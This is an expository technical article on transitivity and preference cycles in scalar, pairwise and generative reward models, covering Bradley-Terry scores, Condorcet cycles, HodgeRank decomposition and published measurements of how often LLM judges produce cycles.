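# Transitivity and preference cycles in pairwise and generative reward models

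## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and preference cycles

A reward model is a machine-learning model that evaluates the output of another model, usually a large language model (LLM). During training, the LLM writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the LLM to make highly graded responses more likely. Developers can do without a reward model where a program can check the answer, as with code that must pass tests. But no program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful. For tasks like this, the reward model is usually trained on comparisons, in which a person reads two drafts and picks the better one, and it learns to predict these choices.

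In a preference cycle, A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model that gives each response a single number cannot produce a cycle, because numbers have an order. A model that compares two responses at a time can produce one, and so can people. Researchers disagree about how to interpret cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats cycles in language models' verdicts mostly as random error that developers should filter out before training. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats cycles as a real feature of human preferences that a single number cannot express.

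*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then train a reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the grades its responses get from the reward model, minus a penalty for differing from the first-stage model. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-graded response every time. If an LLM compares the responses instead of people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

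### Three kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, so grading K responses takes K runs of the model. Two responses are compared by their numbers. Some judges compute the number from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which the judge decides whether a response passes each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Such a judge may be a large language model, but for the purpose of studying cycles it counts as a scalar model, since each response gets one number that does not depend on the other responses. The numbers can't be recovered from a comparison, because "A is better" does not show which criteria A met.

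A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and two responses together and returns the probability that the first is better. Zhang and colleagues describe building one either by attaching a classifier to a language model or by instructing the model to output 1 or 2 and using its raw output for one of those tokens as the score. The number of possible comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Because a language model processes text from left to right, swapping the two responses can change the result. Developers shuffle the order in the training data to reduce this effect, but according to Zhang and colleagues the output stays highly asymmetric.

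A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out its verdict, often after some reasoning. Some grade a single response, but those that matter for preference cycles compare two. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) prompts the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions. A companion prompt adds that the order and length of the responses should not influence the decision. "LLM judge" is a broader term for any language model prompted or trained to pick the better of two responses.

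The judge that NVIDIA built for its Nemotron 3 models does more than choose between two responses. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of both, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each point of difference between its scores and the labelled ones.

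### What developers use now

Reports that developers published in 2025 and 2026 show them starting to use generative judges for tasks that no program can check. DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models, and in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the language model under training judges responses with the help of rubrics. This is evidence of generative judging but not necessarily of pairwise judging. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also judges itself. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic that ranks all the responses to a prompt by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Liu and colleagues call pairwise comparison the de facto standard for training on AI feedback.

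Scalar reward models are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes every reward in its human-preference stage from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open model that scores each response separately. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training of several large models, but notes that developers often document them only in part.

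How a developer arranges the comparisons determines whether a cycle could show up in training. The most thorough arrangement compares all pairs, as NVIDIA does in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). This takes a lot of computation, since 16 responses make 120 pairs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which each response's reward is its average win rate against the rest of its group, and reports that training takes roughly six times as long as with a judge that scores one response at a time.

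To reduce the number of comparisons, *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranges the 16 responses in a ring and compares each with the next, and the last with the first, for 16 comparisons in all. This can reveal a cycle only if all 16 verdicts point the same way around the ring. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, compares every response with one fixed reference. NVIDIA switched to the same arrangement in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), with a response from the open model Gemma 4 31B-it as the reference. Comparing every response with a single reference in effect gives each one a scalar score for how well it does against that reference, so no cycles can appear in training even if the judge is capable of them.

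All-pairs judging is still in use, though. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that is asked for both calibrated scores for two responses and a forced ranking of the two.

### Why scores rule out cycles and pairs do not

Scalar reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the score of response A and r(B) that of response B, then

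P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The proof that such a model cannot cycle takes two lines:

1. If the model favours A over B and B over C, then r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C).
2. So r(A) > r(C), and the model favours A over C.

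Any rule that favours the response with the higher score is transitive, regardless of the particular formula or how large or well trained the network that computes the score is.

Log-odds give another way to prove that the Bradley-Terry model rules out a preference cycle among A, B and C. The log-odds of A against B are the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability of winning to B's, and under Bradley-Terry they equal r(A) − r(B). The log-odds for A against B, B against C and C against A sum to zero because every score cancels. A cycle would require all three to be positive, so their sum could not be zero.

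A pairwise model does not have this constraint. It compares A with B, B with C, and C with A in separate runs, none of which has access to the results of the others. It may therefore prefer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 60%. Each log-odds value is then about 0.41, and the three sum to about 1.22. Training on consistent data may push the model towards consistent verdicts, but its design does not enforce them.

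Position bias alone can produce a preference cycle. If a judge favours whichever response comes first and sees three equally good responses in the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), it will tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Nemotron judge's numerical helpfulness scores don't prevent cycles either, because the judge scores each response with the other one in view. The same response might get a 4 beside one rival and a 3 beside another.

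### Weak and strong transitivity

When a judge or a population compares the same responses many times, the comparisons produce a table of win rates, for which transitivity can be defined more or less strictly. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Win rates of 70% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 55% for A over C satisfy this condition. If A beat C only 45% of the time, the majority preferences would form a cycle.

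Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates. With win rates of 70% and 60% as before, A must now beat C at least 70% of the time, so 80% passes and 55% fails.

Bradley-Terry always satisfies the strong condition, because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, and neither is negative. The table with 70%, 60% and 55% therefore contradicts Bradley-Terry, although it contains no cycle. A poor Bradley-Terry fit does not by itself prove that there is a cycle, and a scalar model could still rank the three responses in the table correctly.

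### Where a cycle can come from

Random error by a single judge is the simplest source of preference cycles. A traveller who lifts three suitcases of nearly equal weight, two at a time, may find the red one heavier than the blue, the blue heavier than the green, and the green heavier than the red. The suitcases have a true order by weight, but the traveller's judgment is imprecise. Liu and colleagues base their work on this account and distinguish random error from consistent bias. A judge that always favours the longer answer makes errors, but its preferences are still transitive because answers can be ordered by length.

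A judge who makes no mistakes can still have cyclic preferences if they use different criteria for different pairs. Suppose a tenant takes the larger of two flats unless the other is at least £50 a month cheaper. Flat A has 60 square metres for £1,000, flat B has 55 for £960, and flat C has 50 for £920. The tenant picks A over B and B over C on size, then C over A on price, and will make the same choices each time they are asked. Raheja and Pochhi also explain human cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and of rock-paper-scissors, where the rules themselves form a cycle.

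The remaining source of cycles is pooling different people's preferences. Three friends may each have a consistent ranking of pizza, curry and sushi, yet two of the three prefer pizza to curry, two prefer curry to sushi, and two prefer sushi to pizza. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it matters for reward models because preference datasets usually combine the choices of many people. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of annotator behind a dataset, and that researchers need rankings of three or more responses to do so.

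An LLM judge is a single judge, but its training data come from many people. A cycle in its verdicts could therefore be an error, a shift in criteria between comparisons, or a majority preference learned from that data.

### What coin flips would produce

A judge that decides every pair by a fair coin flip gives a natural baseline for the rate of cycles. Three responses make three pairs, so without ties there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of verdicts. Six of these are rankings and the other two are cycles, one in each direction, so the coin produces a cycle 25% of the time. Four responses make six pairs and 64 patterns, of which 24 are rankings and 40, or 62.5%, contain a cycle. With five responses, 88% of patterns contain a cycle.

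The baseline therefore depends on which rate a study reports. The triple cycle rate is the share of all sets of three responses whose verdicts form a cycle. Deciding verdicts by coin flip gives a rate of 25%, however many responses there are. The cycle incidence rate is the share of prompts whose responses contain at least one cycle. It rises with the number of responses per prompt, so Liu and colleagues fix that number at four. Ties lower both rates because a tied pair cannot be part of a cycle.

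A stronger baseline than coin flips is a judge that follows a true ranking but gets each pair wrong, independently, with some small probability e. On three responses, this judge produces a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% if it errs one time in ten. On four responses, an error rate of 2% gives a cycle incidence rate of about 6%, and 3% gives about 9%. Liu and colleagues measured 5% to 9% for leading LLM judges, so a small rate of random error could account for those cycles. Random error may not be the cause, though, since a judge that shifts its criteria on a few prompts could produce the same rate.

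## What is proved about scalar scores and cycles

A scalar reward model can never produce a cycle, and wherever majority preferences contain no cycle, some set of scores reproduces them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) proves both results. It also proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, but this result depends heavily on assumptions about the people who compare the responses.

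### Scores exist exactly when there is no cycle

The theorem covers a finite set of responses to one prompt. For each pair, the share of people who prefer one response to the other is given, and no pair splits people exactly in half. Scores "capture" these preferences if X scores higher than Y whenever more than half of the people prefer X to Y. The size of the gap does not matter, so the scores need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula or any other. Such scores exist if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

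The three friends who disagree about pizza, curry and sushi have a Condorcet cycle. Suppose their rankings are these:

| Friend | Ranking | Pizza over curry? | Curry over sushi? | Sushi over pizza? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | pizza, curry, sushi | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | curry, sushi, pizza | no | yes | yes |
| Chloe | sushi, pizza, curry | yes | no | yes |
| Votes in favour | | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

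No scores can capture these majorities, because they would have to put pizza above curry, curry above sushi, and sushi above pizza. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 do capture each friend's own ranking, but adding them up gives each food 6 points. If Chloe swaps her second and third choices, the cycle disappears and the majority ranks curry first, sushi second and pizza third.

To prove that scores exist when there is no cycle, we add the responses to a line one at a time, placing each one just before the first response it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Each response then beats the one directly behind it. Since there are no cycles, it must also beat every response further back, because losing to one would create a cycle. Scores that decrease from the front of the line to the back therefore agree with every majority preference.

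Liu, Long and colleagues also proved that any cycle implies a 3-cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a 3-cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument reduces any longer cycle to a 3-cycle, so researchers who have a verdict on every pair only need to check triples for cycles. If all 16 verdicts in *Nemotron 3 Nano*'s ring of comparisons point the same way around, the judge's verdicts on the pairs it never compared would have to complete a 3-cycle, unless some of them were ties.

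This shortcut can fail when there are ties. Suppose four people rank four responses as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to one. But A ties with C and B ties with D, so there is no 3-cycle. Four people with consistent rankings can never produce one. A 3-cycle would need three majorities of at least three votes each, or nine votes in total, but each person can agree with at most two of the three verdicts, which gives at most eight.

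### Cycles among random rankings

The second theorem assumes that each labeler, a person who compares responses, has a strict ranking of all the responses. In the simpler version, the labelers' rankings are independent and every ranking is equally likely, which voting theorists call the impartial culture. With n responses and at least three labelers, the majority preferences contain a cycle with probability at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the number of labelers or responses.

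Three labelers can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. Six of the 12 assign the friends' three rankings to the labelers in different orders, and the other six produce the reverse cycle. If all 216 ways are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. When n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 25% for 16 responses, 85% for 100 and 99.7% for 300. The true figures are higher because this calculation leaves out triples that span groups. Sixteen responses have 560 triples, of which about 31 are cyclic on average.

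Under this model, more labelers do not help. As their number grows, the chance of a cycle among three given responses approaches 8.8%.

The cycle incidence rate tends to one as the number of responses grows, but the triple cycle rate stays at 5.6% for three labelers, however many responses there are. The paper concludes that reward models are "fundamentally incapable of fully capturing human preferences", which can be true even when scalar scores get nearly every pair right. If 100 responses contain exactly one 3-cycle, no scores capture the preferences in the theorem's sense, but some scores get 4,949 of the 4,950 pairs right. The theorem does not quantify how much a scalar model loses, and Liu, Long and colleagues list that as an open question.

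The more general version allows some responses to be better than others. It uses a model that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Every response has a positive weight, which is the same for all labelers. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. All weights lie between two positive bounds, A and B, which stay fixed as the number of responses grows. The chance of a cycle still tends to one, but the constants now depend on A, B and the number of labelers m. For three labelers, or for five or more, the paper proves that the chance is at least

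1 − exp(−(A² / 6B²)^m × (n − 2) / 3).

The guarantee weakens quickly as labelers are added. If the best response has at most twice the weight of the worst, three labelers need about 29,000 responses before the formula guarantees even a 50% chance of a cycle, and five labelers need more than 16 million. The formula is a loose lower bound and the real chances are much higher, but they also depend on the number of labelers. In Luce's model, a labeler prefers X to Y with probability equal to X's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The population's preferences are therefore transitive, and cycles appear only because a few labelers are sampled from it.

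When three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, the majority preferences of three labelers form a cycle 2.5% of the time, less than half as often as with equal weights. As the number of labelers grows, the majority preferences come to match the order of the weights, and the probability of a cycle falls to zero. The theorem covers the opposite case, in which the number of labelers is fixed and the number of responses grows without limit. If the weights stay within a fixed range, more and more responses are nearly equal in quality, and the labelers will eventually disagree about three of them in a way that produces a cycle.

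### How far this describes real annotators

This set-up has some merit, because a language model can write any number of responses to a prompt, often of similar quality, and few people compare them. But a developer who trains a reward model on many people's choices usually wants it to predict what people in general prefer, and in Luce's model those preferences have no cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues also acknowledge that labelers rank only a few responses in practice.

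The impartial culture describes annotators poorly, because it implies that two of them agree on a pair half the time, while real annotators agree well above chance. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, by Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, argues that it is also the assumption under which cycles are most likely. The exception is a population whose own majority preferences are cyclic, where polling more people makes the cycle more likely to appear.

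Agreement also limits where a Condorcet cycle can occur. A person with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority verdicts in a 3-cycle, so the three majorities cannot average more than two-thirds. Three responses therefore cannot form a cycle if the majority on every pair is 70% or more. Two randomly chosen people also agree less than two-thirds of the time, on average, over the three pairs in a cycle. A dataset on which annotators agree on 75% of pairs can still contain Condorcet cycles, but only among responses on which they agree less often than they do across the dataset.

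The Luce model leaves out the most plausible source of lasting cycles, groups of people with different tastes, because its labelers share one set of weights and differ only by chance. A population with equal numbers of Annas, Bens and Chloes would have cyclic preferences no matter how many people a researcher asked. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated all the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% give a cycle. That figure is a share of conceivable populations, and real populations may be concentrated among those without cycles.

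Majority cycles seem to be rare among voters. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) covers 253 election polls from 59 countries and finds no robust evidence of a cyclic majority in any of them. Polls have many voters and few candidates, so this does not contradict a theorem about few labelers and many responses. The finding is evidence against the impartial culture assumption, under which a cycle among three candidates would appear in about one in eleven large polls.

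Cycles are easy to find when the voters are conflicting criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six measures, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters on which of two language models is better. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The search was wide, since one cycle in any set of three measures and three models was enough to count a subject. Still, a judge who weighs accuracy against brevity is closer to this case than to an election.

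### Transitive preferences that Bradley-Terry cannot fit

Preferences without a cycle can still contradict Bradley-Terry, as the win rates of 70%, 60% and 55% in the previous section did. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 62% of the time, which are log-odds of about 1, 1 and 0.5. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the right order. But under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A over C must be the sum of the other two, which is 2, or a win rate of 88%, so no scores can produce all three win rates.

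The preferences in this example are transitive but not additive. Transitivity depends only on which item wins each pair, while additivity, which Bradley-Terry requires, also constrains the win rates. A cycle always violates additivity. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) places a moderate condition between weak and strong stochastic transitivity. It requires A's win rate against C to be at least the smaller of the other two win rates. The example fails this condition because 62% is less than 73%, so it satisfies only the weak one.

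Preferences are additive exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proved this for complete tables in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), and Strang, Abbott and Thomas proved it for any connected network of comparisons in *The Network HHD* (2020). The cancellation argument from the previous section shows that additive preferences meet this condition. For the converse, we can give A a score of zero and every other response a score equal to its log-odds against A. If every loop through A sums to zero, these scores also match the log-odds for the remaining pairs. Strang and colleagues compare the condition to a currency market in which nobody can make money by changing pounds into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into pounds.

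Three tables that share their first two entries show the range of possibilities:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the loop | Majority preferences | Best scores for A, B, C | Error on each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A, B, C | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | cycle | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

When preferences have no cycles, the theorem guarantees that some set of scores ranks the responses correctly, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model may not find those scores.

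In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two of five labelers rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats both X and Y by three votes to two, and X beats Y unanimously, so the majority order is Z, X, Y. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the fitted scores reproduce the sum of each response's win rates against the others. X's total is 100% + 40% = 140%, and Z's is 60% + 60% = 120%. A higher total means a higher score, so the fitted model puts X first, although most labelers prefer Z. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, found the same failure in games where one player narrowly beats two others, one of whom nearly always beats the other.

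### The score part and the cyclic component

The best scores for the second row of the table, meaning those that minimise the sum of squared errors on the log-odds, are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. When every pair has a log-odds, a response's best score is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting zero against itself. This gives (0 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 for A, (−1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0 for B, and (−1 − 0.5 + 0) / 3 = −0.5 for C.

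These scores predict log-odds of 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C, and 1 for A over C. The errors are +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. Since −0.5 for A over C is the same as +0.5 for C over A, the errors form a loop of A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 0.5. This loop is the cyclic component of the table. The original log-odds are the sum of the scores' predictions and this cyclic component, which scores cannot explain at all.

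Every table of log-odds has a unique split of this kind. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced the split as a ranking method, now called HodgeRank. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original table. In the example, the total is 1² + 1² + 0.5² = 2.25, with 1.5 from the score part and 0.75 from the cyclic component. The cyclic component therefore makes up a third of the total, even though the table contains no preference cycle.

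A pure 3-cycle is the opposite extreme. In the last row of the table, each response wins one comparison by 1 and loses the other by 1. All the averages are zero, so the scores are equal and the whole table is cyclic component. A scalar model fitted to it predicts 50% for every pair, when the true win rates are 73% one way around. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about rock, paper and scissors, which all get the same Elo rating. (Elo, the chess rating system, uses the Bradley-Terry formula.)

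Balduzzi and colleagues also found a cycle among three of the eight Go programs to which they fitted Elo ratings. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Any set of scalar scores must mispredict at least one of these three winners, and the Elo ratings mispredicted two. When the researchers added an approximation of the cyclic component, the model predicted all three correctly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to a reward model for language models, with separate outputs for the transitive and cyclic parts.

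Jiang and colleagues propose using the size of the cyclic component to judge how far to trust a ranking. If it is small, the scores account for most of the data. If it is large, they write, the data are full of cyclic inconsistencies and have no reasonable overall ranking. The second claim is too strong. Log-odds of 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 1 for A over C have a cyclic component of 1.67 on each pair, but A, B, C is clearly the right order. Log-odds of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 for the same pairs have a cyclic component of only 0.1, but they form a cycle. Three responses form a cycle only when the cyclic component is larger than every score gap it opposes. In the first example, it is too small to reverse A's lead of 2.67 over C.

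Other ways of splitting a table have the same problem. Game theorists sometimes write a table as a sum of simpler games, each of which gives every player two numbers. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proves that a table with no cycles can split into two such games, both cyclic.

When some pairs have no comparison, Jiang and colleagues split the part that scalar scores leave unexplained into local inconsistency, which appears in triples, and global inconsistency, which appears only around longer loops. In their example, gourmets disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This inconsistency is local, so a ranking is reliable between the groups but not within them. The ring in *Nemotron 3 Nano* contains no complete triples, so any inconsistency there counts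 as global.

None of these proofs show how large the cyclic component is in real preference data. Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles need not be noise, and Strang and colleagues warn that researchers can easily mistake noise for intransitivity. Any table estimated from a limited number of comparisons has a cyclic component, even if the judge follows Bradley-Terry exactly. If three responses are equally good and a judge compares each pair 100 times, chance alone typically produces a cyclic component of about 0.12 in each pair's log-odds. Noise produces a larger cyclic share in larger tables. Sixteen responses have 120 pairwise log-odds, and scores can account for only 15 of those 120 dimensions. The other 105 belong to the cyclic component, so a table of pure noise would on average be seven-eighths cyclic.

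## How often LLM judges produce cycles

LLM judges form cycles on a small share of triples, but on a large share of prompts when each prompt has many candidates. In most studies that separate true cycles from ties, 0.3% to 4% of triples are cyclic. With four candidates per prompt, 5% to 9% of prompts contain a cycle, and with eight candidates a third to two-thirds do. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and describes cycles as common, variable between models and tasks, and more frequent with weaker judges. The measured cycle rate for the same judge can also be several times higher if researchers count ties differently or change which response comes first.

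### Four candidates per prompt

Liu and colleagues tested the newest judges on prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that has one good response and three worse ones for each prompt. The judge compares all six pairs of responses and answers A, B or tie. About 8% of pairs were ties, which produce no verdict. A prompt counts as cyclic if the remaining verdicts contain a cycle of any length.

Liu and colleagues tested five LLM judges and found that they formed cycles on 5% to 9% of prompts. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The other three judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. Elsewhere they give 6.7% as the maximum, without explaining the difference. This matches the rate for Qwen3-32B with one particular prompt, so 8.2% is the better figure for the highest rate among named models. They do not say whether the judge saw each pair in both orders.

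A cycle on a prompt need not affect which response comes first. If one of four responses beats the other three, it is the Condorcet winner even if those three form a cycle. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) measures cycles and Condorcet winners separately, on 100 prompts with responses from the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One judge gives a single verdict based on a whole checklist of requirements, and the other compares the responses on each checklist item in turn. Both often form cycles once there are enough responses per prompt, though the item-by-item judge does so less often.

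### How the judge's instructions change the rate

Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B four different prompts. All four told it to output only a verdict, without any analysis.

| Instructions to the judge | Prompts with a cycle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed weighted criteria; prefer a clear winner | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| Safety, helpfulness, accuracy and clarity named in one sentence; prefer a clear winner | 6.3% | 84.2% |
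| Short list of criteria; declare a tie only in exceptional cases | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| The same short list; declare a tie whenever in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% |

The prompts in the last two rows are nearly identical except for the instruction about ties, which alone cuts the cycle incidence rate by more than half. The rate falls because the judge calls close pairs ties, not because it ranks better. A judge that called every pair a tie would have a rate of zero.

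Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency trade off, because decisive prompts produce more correct verdicts and more errors. But part of the drop in accuracy may come from the scoring. Their algorithm counts a tie as a wrong answer, although they also state that accuracy excludes ties. With only four prompts, it is also hard to separate the effect of decisiveness from other differences between them.

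*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) varies the judge's prompt to get a more consistent set of verdicts.

### Eight summaries per document

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, measured the triple cycle rate and the share of inputs with a cycle. They used 30 documents from SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and eight summaries of each document. Four judges compared every pair of summaries on four criteria, and each judge judged each pair three times. The judges had to answer A or B, with no ties allowed.

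Eight summaries per document make 28 pairs and 56 triples. In each cell below, the first number is the triple cycle rate and the second is the share of documents with at least one cycle.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% / 33% | 1.2% / 37% | 3.3% / 67% | 1.1% / 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% / 47% | 1.3% / 43% | 2.6% / 53% | 2.0% / 53% |
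| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% / 50% | 2.5% / 57% | 2.4% / 60% | 2.3% / 50% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% / 50% | 3.6% / 63% | 3.4% / 53% | 2.9% / 53% |

A judge that forms cycles in about 1% of triples still forms at least one cycle on a third of documents. Gupta and Kumar argue that researchers who publish only the average triple rate will overestimate how reliable their judge is, and recommend also publishing the share of documents with a cycle.

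The cycles are unevenly spread across documents. On coherence, each judge produced no cycles on at least half the documents, but Mistral produced 17 cyclic triples on its worst document. Eight items can have at most 20, and a judge choosing at random would average 14, so Mistral's verdicts on that document were no more consistent than chance. Gupta and Kumar suggest that the summaries of such documents differ only subtly in quality.

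They also conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, based mainly on a different experiment in which the judges gave numerical ratings. The triple rates suggest the opposite. Averaged over the four judges, they range only from 2.1% for relevance to 2.9% for fluency, while averaged over the criteria, they range from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral. With 30 documents, one document changes the second number in a cell by 3.3 percentage points, so 47% and 53% differ by two documents.

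### Cycles and ties in older judges

The highest reported cycle rates mostly reflect ties. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Both models are several generations old, so their rates are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is the most careful of its kind.

Xu and colleagues used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. They chose three models at a time and had the judge compare their responses to each prompt in pairs. The judge saw each pair four times, twice in each order. The researchers averaged the probability it assigned to each answer across the four runs, rather than using its verdicts. An average above 52.5% counted as a win, below 47.5% as a loss, and anything in between as a tie.

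Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible patterns, of which 14 break transitivity. Only two of the 14 are cycles. In the other 12, a tie causes the violation, as when A beats B and B beats C but A and C tie. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band, so that any average above 50% counted as a win, almost all the remaining violations were true cycles. The table gives the share of prompts with a violation for four sets of models.

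| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

When ties are counted, the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, breaks transitivity about 2.5 to 5.7 times as often as the stronger one. Without ties, the two judges break it about equally often. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo's position bias. When it judges the same pair in both orders, its preferences cancel and average to about 50%, which counts as a tie. Any remaining preference may come from transitive biases, such as favoring long answers.

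GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed more cycles when the models it compared were closer in ability. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all triples of 20 models, with violations most common where both gaps in ability were near zero. Random error would produce this pattern, but so would a judge that switches to different criteria when responses are nearly equal. The increase alone does not show which is the cause.

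### A soft measure of intransitivity

Counting cycles doesn't measure how severe each one is. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, the count is the same whether it prefers A to C 49% of the time or never. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each win rate departs from the one that the other two imply under the Bradley-Terry model.

In the earlier example, the log-odds were 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. The first two imply that A beats C 88% of the time, but the observed rate is 62%. The last two imply that A beats B 38% of the time, but the observed rate is 73%. Xu and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the observed rate is from the implied rate for each pair, then average the three values. Their printed formula is missing a minus sign. The average is zero only if Bradley-Terry fits exactly.

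GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.11 to 0.14 on this measure and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.26 to 0.27, although the two produced similar numbers of cycles. Transitive preferences that are not additive also raise the score. Position bias probably does too, because the formula computes distances before averaging over calls, so opposite errors in the two presentation orders do not cancel as they do in the cycle count.

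### Position bias

How position bias affects the cycle rate depends on the order in which the judge sees the responses. Suppose a judge always picks whichever response comes first:

- If it sees the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), it always forms a cycle.
- If it sees (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C), it never does, because A always wins and C always loses.
- If each pair appears in a random order, its verdicts are coin flips, and it forms a cycle 25% of the time.
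- If it sees every pair in both orders and the researcher averages the results, every pair is a tie and there are no cycles.

The judge is equally useless in all four cases. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good unless we know how the researchers ordered the responses. Gupta and Kumar do not mention swapping the order, and they made too few calls to have asked three times in each order. If the same system's summary always came first, position bias could have hidden cycles in their data.

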